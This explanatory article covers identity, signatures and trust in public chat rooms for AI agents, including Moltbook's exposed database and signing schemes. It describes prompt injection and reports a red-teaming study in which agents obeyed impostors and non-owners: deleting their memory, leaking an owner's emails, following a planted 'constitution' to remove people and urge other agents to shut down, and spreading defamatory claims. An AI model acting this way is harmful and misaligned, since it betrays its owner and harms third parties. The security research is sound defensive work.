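# Identity, signed messages and permission to post for AI agents in public chat rooms

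## How agents post and read in a shared room

Since early 2026, AI agents belonging to different people have been posting to shared online rooms and forums that anyone can read. The largest is Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum where, at least in principle, programs post and people only read. Several small open-source chat services are similar but much smaller. They are minor projects, not standards, but their developers have published specifications that describe in detail how such a room works.

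An *agent* is a program that uses a language model to read, decide and act through tools, which might let it search the web, edit a file, send an email or post a message. Its *owner* is the person or organisation that runs it and on whose behalf it acts. A *room* is an ordered stream of messages that several agents can read and post to, including forums and boards. The *host* is whoever runs the service that stores a room.

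A chatbot waits for somebody to type, but many agents have a *heartbeat*, a timer that wakes them at intervals to check for work, including new messages. Programs send requests to a service through its API, and an agent usually needs an *API key* to post under an account. The key is a secret string that lets whoever holds it post as that account. Some services instead rely on digital signatures, which are strings of characters that a program computes from a text and a secret number called a private key. Anyone can check a signature with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, whoever made the signature held the private key, and nobody has changed the text since.

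### One message, step by step

A developer group called FLOP Labs runs Technocore, a small open chat service. The commands in the trace below come from FLOP Labs' README, *technocore-chat*. Suppose a room holds forty messages and one agent in it has read the first thirty-seven.

1. The agent's heartbeat fires. Its software starts the model with a list of periodic chores, and one of the chores is to look at the room.
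2. The agent sends the host a web request that ends in `since=37`. The host returns messages 38, 39 and 40, oldest first. An agent that is new to the room can leave the number out and get the latest fifty.
3. The agent's software puts the returned text into the model's context, which is all the text the model takes in for one run. The owner's instructions, the agent's notes from earlier runs and the descriptions of its tools sit in the same context.
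4. The model produces its output. That may be a command to post a reply. It may also be nothing, in which case the run ends and the other participants cannot tell that the agent ever looked.
5. If there is a reply, the agent sends it in a second request. The host replaces line breaks and invisible characters with spaces, gives the message the next free number, 41, adds the time and stores it.
6. Every other participant, on its own next poll, asks for messages after number 40 and receives number 41. The reply goes into that agent's context, and the cycle resumes at step 3.

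Agents poll for messages, which means they repeatedly ask the host whether there is anything new. The host doesn't push messages to them, so the same message reaches different agents at very different times. Technocore lets an agent hold a request open for up to ten seconds until a message arrives, which comes close to live conversation. An agent with a four-hour heartbeat may not see the same message until four hours later, along with everything posted since.

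Message numbers determine the order of the conversation, not clock times. The host assigns the numbers one at a time without gaps, so any two readers agree on the sequence, according to *agent-chat*, the manual on another running copy of the same software. An agent cannot reserve a number in advance. If someone else posts message 41 while the model is still composing its reply, the reply becomes message 42, even though the model had not seen message 41 when it wrote it.

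### What differs from a chat among people

Everything an agent's software fetches from a chat room becomes input to its model, in the same stream of text as the owner's instructions. The model can't skim past messages as a person would. This allows *prompt injection*, in which somebody places text where an agent will read it so that the agent treats it as an instruction. For example, a stranger could post a message asking every agent to forward its owner's latest invoice to some address, and a model might treat that message as a task.

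FLOP Labs advises treating messages and sender names "as data, never as instructions". This is sensible, but a host can't enforce it because someone else runs the model that decides how to treat a message. The host can still clean the text. The *agent-chat* manual gives hidden instructions as one reason for stripping invisible characters, because a message could otherwise look harmless to a person but contain commands that only the model reads.

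Agents can also post around the clock. For *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), the Brazilian magazine Exame collected 24,538 Moltbook posts through the forum's public API. An account called vina averaged 410 posts a day, or one every three and a half minutes. Three accounts posted at such regular intervals, roughly three minutes apart, that Exame took them to be running on an automatic schedule. An owner can leave an agent posting like this unattended, but may have chosen its subject and tone beforehand. Constant posting is therefore good evidence of automation but poor evidence that the agent chose its own topics.

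The most consequential difference between agents and human participants is what else an agent can reach. Many Moltbook participants run on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant by the programmer Peter Steinberger. The Associated Press reported in *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook* (2026), published by Fortune, that OpenClaw runs on the owner's own machine, where it can open and manage files, and connects to messaging apps such as Discord and Signal. Some owners bought a separate computer for it, believing it then couldn't harm their main one. In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, the software developer Willison (2026) pointed out that these owners were still connecting the assistant to their private email and data. A well-phrased request in a malicious post may therefore give its writer access to an agent owner's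 mailbox, files and saved passwords, which is not usually a risk when a person reads the post.

In ordinary use, agents take less from one another than the volume of posts would suggest. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*, examined 1.55 million comments from the forum's first three weeks and classed 93% of them as independent responses to a post, with no dialogue between commenters. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tracked how the content of agents' posts changed over time and found that agents hardly adapted to those they interacted with. They attribute each agent's course mostly to its underlying model or initial prompt. Neither study offers reassurance about prompt injection, because both cover what agents write in public over days and weeks, while an injected instruction needs to work only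 once and may act on a tool whose use never shows up in a post.

### Moltbook, Technocore and Parley

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook in late January 2026; Ben Parr is its co-founder. The site organises posts, comments and votes by subject into communities called submolts. An owner signs up an agent by sending it a link to a *skill*, a file of plain-language instructions and commands the agent can run. The January version, which Willison reproduced, had instructions for the agent to save several files to the owner's machine, register an account and add an entry to its heartbeat list. Under that entry, if at least four hours had passed since its last visit, the agent would fetch another file from Moltbook's site and follow it.

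Willison worried about this last step because thousands of agents had been told to keep fetching new instructions from one web address, and their safety depended on whoever controlled it. The address had a new owner less than six weeks after he wrote.

According to Exame, the basic procedure was much the same in October. The agent receives an API key and a link, which its owner uses to claim the account by confirming an email address and publishing a code on X. To post, the agent's software sends a title, a text and the name of a submolt. Moltbook may then set a "reverse captcha", a puzzle meant to be easy for a language model and slow for a person, before publishing the post. The documentation now recommends that the agent visit every thirty minutes to check its notifications, answer comments, read the feed and vote. The account's security depends on the key, and in the forum's first week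 researchers found keys exposed to anyone who looked at the source of its pages.

Technocore has no accounts. An agent types a nickname along with its message, and nothing stops another agent from typing the same one. Technocore is this open because some agents can only fetch web pages. FLOP Labs therefore let agents post by fetching an address that contains the room, the nickname and the text. Agents limited to fetching pages can't compute a signature either, so signing is optional in most rooms. *agent-chat* cautions that a signature "proves possession of a key and nothing else".

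By contrast, Parley, one of several software projects with that name, uses invitation-only rooms. Its draft specification, dated 25 April 2026, is available through Docs.rs' *agent-rooms 0.1.0*, the documentation of a software package that implements the core of the protocol. The specification describes rooms for agents with different owners and identifies each agent by a public key. The agent that creates a room lists the public keys of those it invites. An invited agent must sign an acceptance before it can post, and it must sign every message after that. Much as on Technocore, an agent reads by requesting everything after a given number, but the host rejects any request that does not name a participant's key.

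Parley's participants also take turns in a fixed order, so two replies cannot cross as messages 41 and 42 did above. On Technocore, an agent with nothing to add just ends its run. In Parley, the turn moves on only when its holder posts, and the specification on Docs.rs lists no operation for passing, so a silent agent holds up everyone until it or the room's creator closes the room. A Parley room also closes by itself when it reaches its message limit, which the creator can set as high as 1,000. The default is 40, which would have ended the exchange above before message 41.

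### How large Moltbook is, and who owns it

Moltbook's own count of registered agents is the most quoted figure, but it is a poor guide to how many agents take part. The early-February row below comes from *Security concerns and skepticism are bursting the bubble of Moltbook*, an Associated Press explainer in The Independent.

| Date (2026) | Registered agents | Another count from about the same time | Source |
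|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January | 32,912 | 3,130 posts and 22,046 comments | Willison |
| Early February | over 1.6 million | about 17,000 human owners | The Independent |
| Mid-February | over 2.8 million | 6,926 accounts with a post between 10 and 16 February | Chen and colleagues |
| 1 October | 2.92 million | 214,000 accounts verified and linked to a human | Exame |

Registration is easy, and a program can do it in bulk. Gal Nagli of the security firm Wiz said that he had his own agent register one million accounts. If the site's total of 1.6 million included them, they made up more than half of it. The owner count in the same row comes from Wiz's inspection of the database and implies more than ninety registered agents per owner. Nearly all the growth came in the first three weeks, and the total rose by little more than 100,000 between mid-February and October.

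The number of accounts that post is a better measure of activity. Chen and colleagues found 32,644 accounts that posted between 27 January and 6 February, but only 6,926 in the week from 10 February, or about one in every 400 registered accounts. These figures are minimums for activity, since an agent can read, comment and vote without posting. The 214,000 verified accounts include any that a human claimed at some point, and many may have been inactive since.

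After the first rush, a wave of spam hit the platform, mostly automated posts for minting cryptocurrency tokens, and the platform deleted 57,093 posts. Chen and colleagues describe an engagement collapse, because the average post got 31.7 comments before the spam and 1.7 after it, when more than half of posts got none. Li and colleagues, who cover much the same weeks, describe a burst that levelled off at a high rate of activity. They measured total posts, comments and upvotes, which can stay high while most posts go unanswered, so both accounts may be right.

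In Exame's sample, ten accounts wrote 52% of the posts from June to September, compared with 6% for the ten busiest during the viral phase. Moltbook advertised more than 33,000 submolts, yet 80% of the recent posts were in the one called "general". Posts with terms about consciousness and existence fell from 5.4% to 1.1% of the sample, while posts about the engineering of agents rose from 15.7% to 27.6%. Exame sorted posts by keywords, so the topic percentages are rough, but the direction of the change is clear.

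Meta announced its acquisition of Moltbook on 10 March 2026 without disclosing the terms, and said that it was hiring Schlicht and Parr. Goodwin (2026), the law firm that advised Octane AI on the deal, confirms the acquisition. Within days, new terms of service made users responsible for whatever their agents do, Digital Today reported, citing Business Insider. Meta also let existing users continue for the time being but hinted that this might not last, according to Dada in *Meta acquires AI agent network Moltbook*. The arrangement has lasted almost seven months so far, and on 1 October Exame could still collect new posts through the public API. A few very active accounts now write most of the posts on the forum.

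## Accounts, owners and the question of who is posting

Ten accounts wrote half of the recent posts in Exame's Moltbook sample, but they may not be ten separate agents or have ten separate owners. An account is the host's record of a participant, and the host usually knows little about who or what is using it. "Who posted this?" can refer to at least five things, each of which can change independently.

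| Level | What it is | How it can change on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Display name | The label next to a message | The sender types a different one |
| Account | The host's record of a participant and its posts | Somebody else gets hold of the key |
| Running agent | One installation of the software, with its instructions, notes and tools | The owner connects a different program to the account |
| Model | The language model that produces the text | The owner switches to another model |
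| Owner | The person or organisation that runs the agent | Another person takes over the machine or the account |

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for an agent identity system, lists attacks on several of these levels. One party can run a swarm of agents with valid identities. Somebody can swap in an altered model while an agent is running, and an owner can disown what the agent did. An impostor can also present another agent's credentials, which is the only one of these attacks that even a perfect credential check would stop.

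### Nicknames and API keys

Participants in Technocore choose their own nicknames, so a nickname proves nothing about the sender. Nicknames still help participants follow a conversation, as long as nobody in the room has a reason to choose a misleading one.

An API key establishes a little more. The agent's software includes the key in each request, and the host looks up which account it belongs to and publishes the message under that account's name. A match shows that the sender had the key, which normally means the same party is posting as before.

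The key does not show whether a person or an agent sent the request. A person can type the same request into a command line, and the host receives the same data. *Hacking Moltbook*, the security firm Wiz's account of inspecting the forum, includes an "agent" post that somebody made with an ordinary web request. The key also does not identify the model, so an owner could replace one model with another and the account would look the same.

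The host checks only whether the key string matches, so it can't tell a thief with a copied key from the agent. The original key also keeps working, so the owner may notice nothing until a strange post appears. Digital signatures reduce this risk because the private key never has to leave the agent's machine.

### How an owner claims a Moltbook account

Moltbook ties an agent's account to a person, the owner, who claims it by email and with a code on X. According to a copy of Moltbook's skill file on ClawHub, a registry where OpenClaw users share skills, the agent's software first sends Moltbook a name and a short description. Moltbook returns an API key, a claim link and a verification code such as "reef-X4B2". The agent saves the key and passes the link to its owner.

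A successful claim proves that, at one moment, somebody with the claim link could also read a particular inbox and post from a particular X account. This prevents a prankster from naming a stranger as the owner of an abusive agent, because the prankster would need access to the stranger's X account to publish the code there. Readers can also see the X handle on the agent's profile, so they know where to complain.

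How useful an owner's X handle is to readers depends on the account behind it. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) looked at 18,651 X accounts that owned Moltbook agents and found that 30.9% had no followers. Another 6.7% had handles made of five letters and eight digits, a pattern typical of automated sign-ups. Some of these people may have opened an X account just to register an agent, so an empty profile doesn't prove bad intent, but it gives readers almost nothing to help them find the person behind the agent.

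The claim also happens only once, so it doesn't show that the owner saw or approved any later post, or still controls the agent. It doesn't show that a language model runs the account either, because a person can carry out every step by hand. Most registered accounts don't have even this claim. The 214,000 accounts that Exame counted as verified in October are about 7% of the total.

### The exposed database

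At the end of January 2026, anyone who found the database key in Moltbook's JavaScript, which every visitor's browser downloads, could have taken over any account on the site. Wiz found it within minutes of browsing. The database ran on Supabase, where such a key is harmless if the developer has also set rules for which rows a visitor may read or change. Moltbook had no such rules, so the database answered Wiz's test query as though an administrator had sent it.

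The reply contained agents' API keys. About 1.5 million keys could be read this way, along with the tokens for claiming accounts and the verification codes. Anyone who copied a key could post and send private messages as that agent, and the exposed keys included those of the best-known agents.

Even without an agent's key, a stranger could misattribute a post by changing what an account had already published, rather than adding a new post as a thief with a stolen key can. After Moltbook blocked access to the sensitive tables, Wiz found that it could still write to the public ones, and it replaced the title and text of an existing post. Wiz concluded that this write access cast doubt on all posts and votes from the period of exposure, but it could not say who else had used it.

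Wiz first contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and Moltbook finished the last repair at 01:00. Closing the database did not disable keys that someone might already have copied, so Moltbook had to replace them. According to Li, it reset every agent's key before it reopened on 3 February after a shutdown.

### Many accounts with one owner

In the same database, the roughly 17,000 owners had an average of 88 agents each. This average may be inflated by Gal Nagli's bulk registrations. Moltbook did not limit how fast anyone could register, and Neowin reports that he created more than 400,000 accounts, while Nagli has spoken of a million. Without his accounts, the average drops to between about 30 and 65. It would be lower still without accounts that nobody ever claimed.

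Li's data, which run up to 10 February, cover 55,932 agents that wrote something. If each belonged to one of the 18,651 X accounts, the average was about three agents per owner. The figure of 88 therefore reflects how easy registration was more than how many agents a typical owner was running.

One owner may have good reasons to run several agents, and this isn't deceptive if readers can tell that the agents share an owner. *Sybil accounts* are accounts that one party controls but presents as independent, for example to make a claim look widely shared. API keys don't prevent this, because each Sybil account has its own valid key. The owner's claim helps only if the host limits how many agents each X account can claim, and Li reports that one person could control hundreds of agents.

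Outsiders will find it hard to prove that several accounts have the same operator. Li's strongest example is four accounts, EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone, which wrote 32.4% of the comments in the first data set. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Separate scripts watching the newest posts would also comment close together, so the gap alone is not conclusive. The dates are stronger evidence, because 99.8% of the group's comments with a readable time were posted on a single day, 5 February. However, the group's comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, which Li concedes could point to several operators. One operator using many different prompts would produce the same variety.

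Similar names are a weaker clue to shared ownership. Li found 6,823 agents, 31% of those in the first data set, in groups of three or more that shared a base name. The largest group had 167 agents whose names began with "coalition_node". But Li removed numbers and endings such as "bot" and "ai" before comparing names, and one of the biggest groups was simply "Gpt", which unrelated owners could easily have picked.

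Bursts of posts are easy to see. In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) identified two spam campaigns on Moltbook that peaked at about 5,000 posts in one minute. A burst like this shows that somebody automated the posting, but not whether a language model was involved.

### Telling a scheduled agent from a prompted one

Even when an account has one agent and one honest owner, a reader may want to know whether the agent posted on its own schedule or because its owner had just told it to. Li tried to distinguish the two by looking at when posts were made. An agent that wakes on a heartbeat should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person gives instructions at irregular times.

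The measure is the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 4 hours give a value of about 0.1. Gaps of half an hour, 1 hour, 12 hours and 3 hours give more than 1. Li labelled accounts below 0.5 as autonomous, accounts above 1.0 as human-influenced, and the rest as ambiguous.

Li published two versions of the study five days apart. The first covered about ten days and included accounts with at least three posts. The second covered fourteen days, required at least five posts and no longer counted comments.

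| | 7 February | 12 February |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts in the data | 22,020 | 55,932 |
| Accounts with enough posts to classify | 7,807 | 9,838 |
| Autonomous | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| Ambiguous | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| Human-influenced | 36.8% | 54.8% |

Such a large shift in five days calls for caution, and the method also has problems that more data would not fix. A heartbeat determines when an agent checks the forum, but the agent may decide not to post. Suppose an agent wakes exactly every four hours and posts on a random fraction *p* of its visits. The coefficient of variation is then √(1 − *p*), which falls below 0.5 only if the agent posts on more than three visits out of four. An agent that posts on half of its visits scores 0.71 and counts as ambiguous, even though no person prompted its posts.

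The shutdown makes this worse. An agent that posts twenty times, exactly four hours apart except for one 44-hour gap while Moltbook was offline, scores about 1.5, well into the human-influenced range. Li describes removing gaps shorter than one second but no correction for the outage. This may partly explain why the autonomous share was so much higher when Li looked at short periods after the restart (47.9% for 3 to 6 February and 39.3% for 7 to 10 February).

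Technical faults also make posting less regular. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, ran six OpenClaw agents during the same weeks and found that scheduled tasks often failed to start. Errors also occur in the other direction, because a simple script on a timer would count as autonomous without using a language model. The accounts that Li labelled autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, whereas a four-hour heartbeat with one post per visit gives six.

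Li relies on the shutdown as the main check on the method. Moltbook had reset the keys, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing. Li takes this to mean that human-operated agents returned first. But Li also explains the high autonomous share after the restart by saying that heartbeat agents needed no reconfiguration and came back before the humans did, which contradicts the first explanation. An early return may only show that an owner was paying attention, and an attentive owner can run an agent on a heartbeat.

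Li also gives inconsistent dates for the start of the shutdown, 31 January in some places and 1 February in another. Only the later date gives a shutdown of 44 hours, and Wiz was still editing a live post after midnight on 1 February. Yet the comparisons of posts before and after the shutdown use 31 January as the dividing line. Li warns that the work went from data collection to manuscript in under three weeks, with heavy use of AI tools, and that errors may remain.

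The result that drew the most attention was that none of six viral phenomena, including claims of consciousness and a mock religion called Crustafarianism, began with a clearly autonomous account. But timing was available for only four of the accounts that posted first, and if 15.3% of accounts are autonomous, four picked at random would include none about half the time. Li also points out that these topics became rarer after the restart, but so did posts about "my human", a phrase that Moltbook had suggested to agents in its own skill file, so the decline doesn't show that people had been pushing these topics.

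The 54.8% is therefore a poor estimate of how much people were steering, and a score can't establish whether someone was steering a particular account. But this doesn't show that the viral posts were the agents' own idea. People also steer agents in ways that don't affect the timing of posts. Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) quotes an MIT Technology Review article that called the bots' posts "more puppetry than autonomy", because people create the accounts and write the prompts. 10a Labs prefer the term "delegated agency", meaning that the owner writes files that set an agent's personality, beliefs and posting rules, and the agent posts and replies within them.

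### Tests meant to keep people out

Moltbook's reverse captcha is one of several attempts to make a CAPTCHA that admits agents and stops people. But a person can use a computer to pass such a test, and one that is easy for a language model may be even easier for a short script.

Moltter, a small Twitter-like service for agents, requires a new agent to multiply two four-digit numbers to register, according to ClawKit, a directory of agent skills. The answer printed in the example is wrong by 4,000. A person with a calculator could pass the multiplication test, so it doesn't show whether an agent or a person is registering.

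BOTCHA, a guestbook that claims to admit only agents, sets a harder calculation on raw bytes, which no person could do by hand within the thirty-second limit. But the page also gives visitors a text to paste into any AI agent, so a person can decide to post a message and have it appear within a minute. *aCAPTCHA* (2026) develops the same idea more formally, with a time threshold that an AI system can meet and an unaided person can't. A person using an AI system could still pass.

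In *Proof-of-Agentness*, Xu and Li (2026) ask the narrower question of whether a language model took part in an interaction. They want to separate agents from simple scripts, which can flood a service at almost no cost.

1. The host keeps a private collection of story templates and matching questions.
2. For each test it picks a template and fills in random names and values, so it knows all the facts of the story.
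3. It computes the correct answer directly from those facts.
4. The agent receives only the finished story and the question, and has to work out the answer by reading.
5. The host compares the agent's answer with its own.

Eight language models reached an overall accuracy of 96.5% on 100 such challenges and used an average of 1,647 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. The test depends on keeping the templates secret. Someone who collects enough challenges could reconstruct the templates and write a script to answer them, so Xu and Li recommend replacing the templates from time to time. The test also doesn't exclude people, who can read a story and answer a question about it.

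They also tried to recognise agents by their browsing behaviour, without a puzzle. In 720 visits to complete shopping tasks, four classifiers distinguished people, scripts and agents with 95.8% average accuracy. The visits came from only twelve people, six script set-ups and three agent set-ups, so the figure may not hold for the variety of software on the open web. An agent that posts through an API also gives a host much less to observe than one that moves around a web page.

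All these puzzles share a weakness, which is that solving the puzzle is separate from writing the post. A person can write a post, give the puzzle to a chatbot and submit both. 10a Labs found that Moltbook's puzzle could be passed this way or by hand. The registry ClawHub, reviewing a skill that generates reverse CAPTCHAs, advises users to treat the results as playful or advisory, not as proof of identity.

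### Whom an agent obeys

An agent that reads a message also has to work out who sent it, because that can affect whether it carries out the sender's requests. Shapira and colleagues tested this on their six agents in February 2026. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to Discord, and could run commands with almost no restrictions. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail. Most of the researchers were "non-owners", the study's term for people with no authority over the agent they were talking to.

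An agent called Ash belonged to a researcher named Chris, and a non-owner changed their Discord display name to "Chris". In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash noticed that the account still had the non-owner's user ID and refused. The non-owner then opened a new private channel. There, Ash had no record of the earlier conversation, accepted the name and followed instructions to delete the files that held its memory and settings. The impostor could also rename the agent and reassign administrative access.

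Discord had correctly kept the accounts apart, but the agent relied on the display name even though the account's ID was available. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's standing instructions. This would help on Discord, but an agent that also reads email and several forums would need a reliable identifier for its owner on each.

In other cases nobody pretended to be the owner, and the agents obeyed anyway. The agents Mira and Doug listed and transferred files for a researcher who had no authority over them. Another non-owner told Ash that time was running out and asked for a table of recent emails. Ash returned 124 records, most of them unrelated to that person, and, when asked, the full text of nine messages. Ash could have known who was asking, but it had no firm rule that this person's requests needed the owner's permission, and better identification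 alone would not have given it one.

Social pressure also worked. Ash had named several researchers in a public post, and one of them complained. He rejected every remedy the agent offered until it had deleted names from its memory and agreed to leave the Discord server. Ash reversed that decision as soon as its owner, Chris, sent a message saying that the server was Ash's. So the agent gave its owner's word more weight than other people's, but only after the owner had noticed and stepped in.

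A non-owner could also gain lasting influence through a document. One researcher persuaded Ash to write a "constitution" for the Discord server with him and to save a link to it in its memory. The researcher could still edit the linked page, and he later added invented holidays with special rules and a list of banned members. When reminded of the document, Ash followed the edited version, trying to persuade other agents to shut down and removing people from the server. It also sent the link to another agent without being asked.

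The agents resisted some attempts to manipulate them. Doug refused to arrange a meeting with its owner for a stranger, but gave away the owner's private email address in the process. Mira and Doug refused to hand over their configuration files, and in another exchange one agent warned another that a researcher was manipulating it. Shapira and colleagues looked for failures that could happen and did not measure how often they happen. The agents also had more freedom on their machines than a careful owner would allow.

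In one case, a researcher posing as the agent's owner described an invented emergency, made defamatory claims about somebody and told the agent to spread the message. The agent sent it to its whole mailing list and tried to publish it on Moltbook. The post would have come from the real agent, with a valid key, on an account that its real owner had claimed, but without the owner's knowledge.

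## Signing a message and checking the signature

Only the host can check an API key, so everyone else has to trust the name the host displays. Readers can check a digital signature themselves, but the host still decides which messages to hand out and in what order. Readers can catch the host cheating only on details the author signed.

### From key pair to checked message

Parley and Technocore both use Ed25519, a common signature scheme from the internet standard RFC 8032. Posting a signed message takes five steps.

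1. The agent's software draws 32 random bytes as its private key and computes a 32-byte public key from them. It does this only once.
2. For each message, the software puts the text and a few other details, such as the room, into one exact string of bytes.
3. It computes a 64-byte signature from that string and the private key.
4. It sends the host the message, the public key and the signature, but not the private key.
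5. The host rebuilds the string from what it received and checks the signature against the public key. If the check fails, it rejects the message. A reader who has the same items can repeat the check later.

The mathematics uses an elliptic curve, which for this purpose is a set of points with a rule for adding them. Everyone knows one fixed point *B*. The private key determines a large secret number *a*, and the public key is the point *A* = *aB*, meaning *B* added to itself *a* times. Getting from *a* to *A* is fast, but nobody knows a practical way back. To sign a message *M*, the software derives a one-off number *r* from the private key and *M*, and then computes

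*R* = *rB*, *h* = H(*R*, *A*, *M*), *S* = *r* + *ha*

H is a hash function, which turns any input into an unpredictable-looking number of fixed size. The signature consists of *R* and *S*, with *S* reduced to 32 bytes by dividing it by a fixed number and keeping the remainder. To check the signature, a program computes *h* the same way and tests whether *SB* = *R* + *hA*. This holds for a genuine signature because *SB* = *rB* + *haB*. If *M* has changed at all, *h* is different and the test fails.

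### Why one extra space matters

The hash function operates on bytes, regardless of their meaning. Agents usually send messages as JSON, a text format made of labelled fields, and the same content can be written in many ways. Suppose an agent signs the first line below, a message cut down to two fields.

| Bytes used in the check | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `{"body":"hello","turn_n":1}` | 27 bytes | Verifies |
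| `{"body": "hello", "turn_n": 1}` | 30 bytes | Fails |
| `{"turn_n":1,"body":"hello"}` | 27 bytes | Fails |

Most programs would treat all three as the same message. Parley therefore requires one form, with field names in alphabetical order and no spaces between fields. Times must end in "+00:00", not "Z", although both mean UTC, and Parley forbids decimal numbers because programs write them differently. Bordei's *agent-rooms-rs*, the introduction to the software package that implements these rules, demonstrates that flipping one bit in the first byte of a signed message makes verification fail. The package includes 25 test cases to check that programs in different languages produce the same bytes, according to *Architecture*, its design notes.

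An extra space added on the way to the host does not make the signature check fail, because the host puts the fields back into the prescribed form first.

In Technocore, the agent signs a plain string rather than JSON. The string joins the room name, a nonce and the message with vertical bars, as in `lobby|7|hello`. The host replaces line breaks and invisible characters with spaces, so the agent has to sign the cleaned version. If it signs text that still contains a line break, the host refuses the message.

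*technocore-py*, an independent client for the service, lists this among three easy mistakes. The others are signing the message without the room and nonce, and using a nonce that is no higher than the last. FLOP Labs describes the cleaning rule in prose rather than byte by byte, so the client accepts only printable ASCII characters, which the rule doesn't change. An early version also ignored error responses, so it reported a full day of weather forecasts as published while the host refused 32 requests in a row and the room stayed empty.

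### What Parley and Technocore sign

The table compares the message format in the Parley specification on Docs.rs with the one in FLOP Labs' README.

| Detail | Parley | Technocore |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Public key, signed | Public key, sent alongside the signed text |
| Text | Signed, up to 16,384 bytes | Signed after cleaning, up to 4,096 characters |
| Room | Random room ID, signed | Room name, signed |
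| Time | Author's clock, signed; the host rejects times more than 60 seconds off | Host's clock, unsigned |
| Position | Turn number, signed | Host's sequence number, unsigned |
| Defence against replay | Turn number and time | Nonce, signed |

Technocore leaves the author's key out of the signed text, which is harmless because the Ed25519 hash already includes it. It also leaves out the time and sequence number, which matters more. *agent-chat* explains that an agent can't know either of them when it signs. In Parley, the author proposes the next turn number, and the host rejects the message if the number is wrong. This works because only one agent may post at a time. If five agents in an open room all signed a message as number 41, four of them would have to sign again.

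Technocore's signed text names the room but not the host. Several copies of the software are running, and each can have a room called "lobby". Somebody who captures a signed request to one lobby could therefore send it to another host's lobby. The signature would still verify there, even years later, because the request contains no timestamp. Parley gives rooms random IDs, so two honest hosts are very unlikely to have rooms with the same ID.

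A reader needs the signature to repeat the check, and Parley returns it with every message. According to the *agent-chat* manual, a stored message can be verified again later, but the fields it lists for readers are the full key and the nonce, without the signature. *technocore-ts*, another independent client (nonce-sense, 2026), treats the key that Technocore displays as the host's confirmation that the signature was valid. A reader who has only this confirmation has to trust the host, and a dishonest host could put any message under any key.

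Technocore's text view shortens keys to something like "z6Mk…2doK", because fifty full identifiers would take up about 1,200 tokens of an agent's context. Every Ed25519 key in this notation starts with "z6Mk", so only the last four characters tell authors apart. Each character has 58 possible values, so an impostor would need to generate about 58⁴, or 11.3 million, key pairs to find one that looks the same. An ordinary computer can do this in minutes. An agent that needs to know who wrote a message should compare the full key, which the service provides in its JSON output.

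### What a dishonest host can still do

If readers have the signatures and the correct full keys, and the host has none of the private keys, the host can't change a message or write a new one in an agent's name on either service. It can still refuse or delete messages.

In Parley, deleting a message from the middle of a conversation leaves a gap in the turn numbers, and swapping two messages puts the numbers out of order. Deleting the end of a conversation leaves no gap, so a reader who receives turns 1 to 5 can't tell whether turn 6 exists. The specification on Docs.rs concludes that a compromised host cannot silently rewrite history, which holds for changes to a message's wording but not for deletions at the end.

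A Parley host can also skip an agent. Turns rotate among agents that have accepted their invitations. The host tells participants who has accepted but doesn't pass on the signed acceptances, so it could falsely report that an agent never accepted and give its turn to the next one. The host could also show different participants different versions of a turn. If it falsely rejects Alice's turn 5 as out of date, her software may have the model write and sign a new reply. The host then has two validly signed versions of turn 5, and can show one to Bob and the other to Carol.

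Technocore's host has more freedom because it assigns both the order and the times. Consider three signed messages:

- 38, Bob: "Shall we wait until Monday?"
- 39, Alice: "Yes."
- 40, Bob: "Shall we pay the invoice now?"

If the host moves Alice's answer to the end and renumbers the messages, she appears to have approved the payment, and all three signatures are still valid.

Nonces give readers a partial check. Each key's nonces must increase within a room, so a reader who sees one author's nonces go down knows that something is wrong. This doesn't help in the example, because Alice wrote only one message and her nonce has no fixed relation to Bob's. If an agent numbers its messages 1, 2, 3, a missing nonce also suggests a missing message. But many clients use the clock as a nonce, and gaps are then normal. 0xWarg2's *technocore-kit*, for example, uses the time in nanoseconds. A reader who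 knows that a client does this can compare the author's signed time with the host's.

The host can also withhold the latest messages on Technocore, just as in Parley.

### Linking messages and publishing a log

Authors could make most of these tricks visible by signing a hash of the previous message along with their own message. A common hash function, SHA-256, turns a text of any length into 32 bytes, and nobody knows how to find two texts with the same result. If message 42 contains the hash of message 41, the host can't remove, replace or move message 41 without breaking the link.

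The host will also find it much harder to keep showing Bob and Carol different versions of a message. The next author's link will match only one version, so from then on the host has to keep Bob and Carol in separate conversations. They will discover this as soon as they compare their latest hashes over a channel the host doesn't control. A withheld final message also stays hidden until they compare hashes, because nothing the reader has received links to it.

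*x0x*, a peer-to-peer network for agents, uses a hash chain to record changes to a group's state. Each change gets a revision number, the hash of the previous state and an administrator's signature. Messages in public groups include the hash of the group's state when the author sent them, which ties each message to the group's rules at that time. The chain would not reveal a missing chat message because it links only group states.

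In a busy open room, two agents may answer message 40 at the same moment and both link to it, so the chain turns into a branching graph. A smaller remedy is for an agent to include in its signed reply only a reference to the message it is answering. *agentgram chat* requires this for acknowledgements, results and error reports. In the example above, the reference would have tied Alice's "Yes" to Monday. The reference is more reliable if the original message's ID is a hash of its content, as in *Agora*, an early-stage coordination network for agents, because the ID then can't point to a changed text.

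The host could instead publish a log. At regular intervals, it would sign a statement with the number of messages in the room and a single hash covering all of them, and independent observers would keep copies. If the host later removed message 41, its new hash would conflict with the one it had already signed, and anyone could check this. Web browsers use public logs of this kind, known as Certificate Transparency, to help catch wrongly issued website certificates. Observers still have to compare copies, since a host could show different logs to different people. The log also can't show that the host never added a message to it. To show that, the sender needs a receipt that the host signed when the message arrived.

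### Replaying an old message

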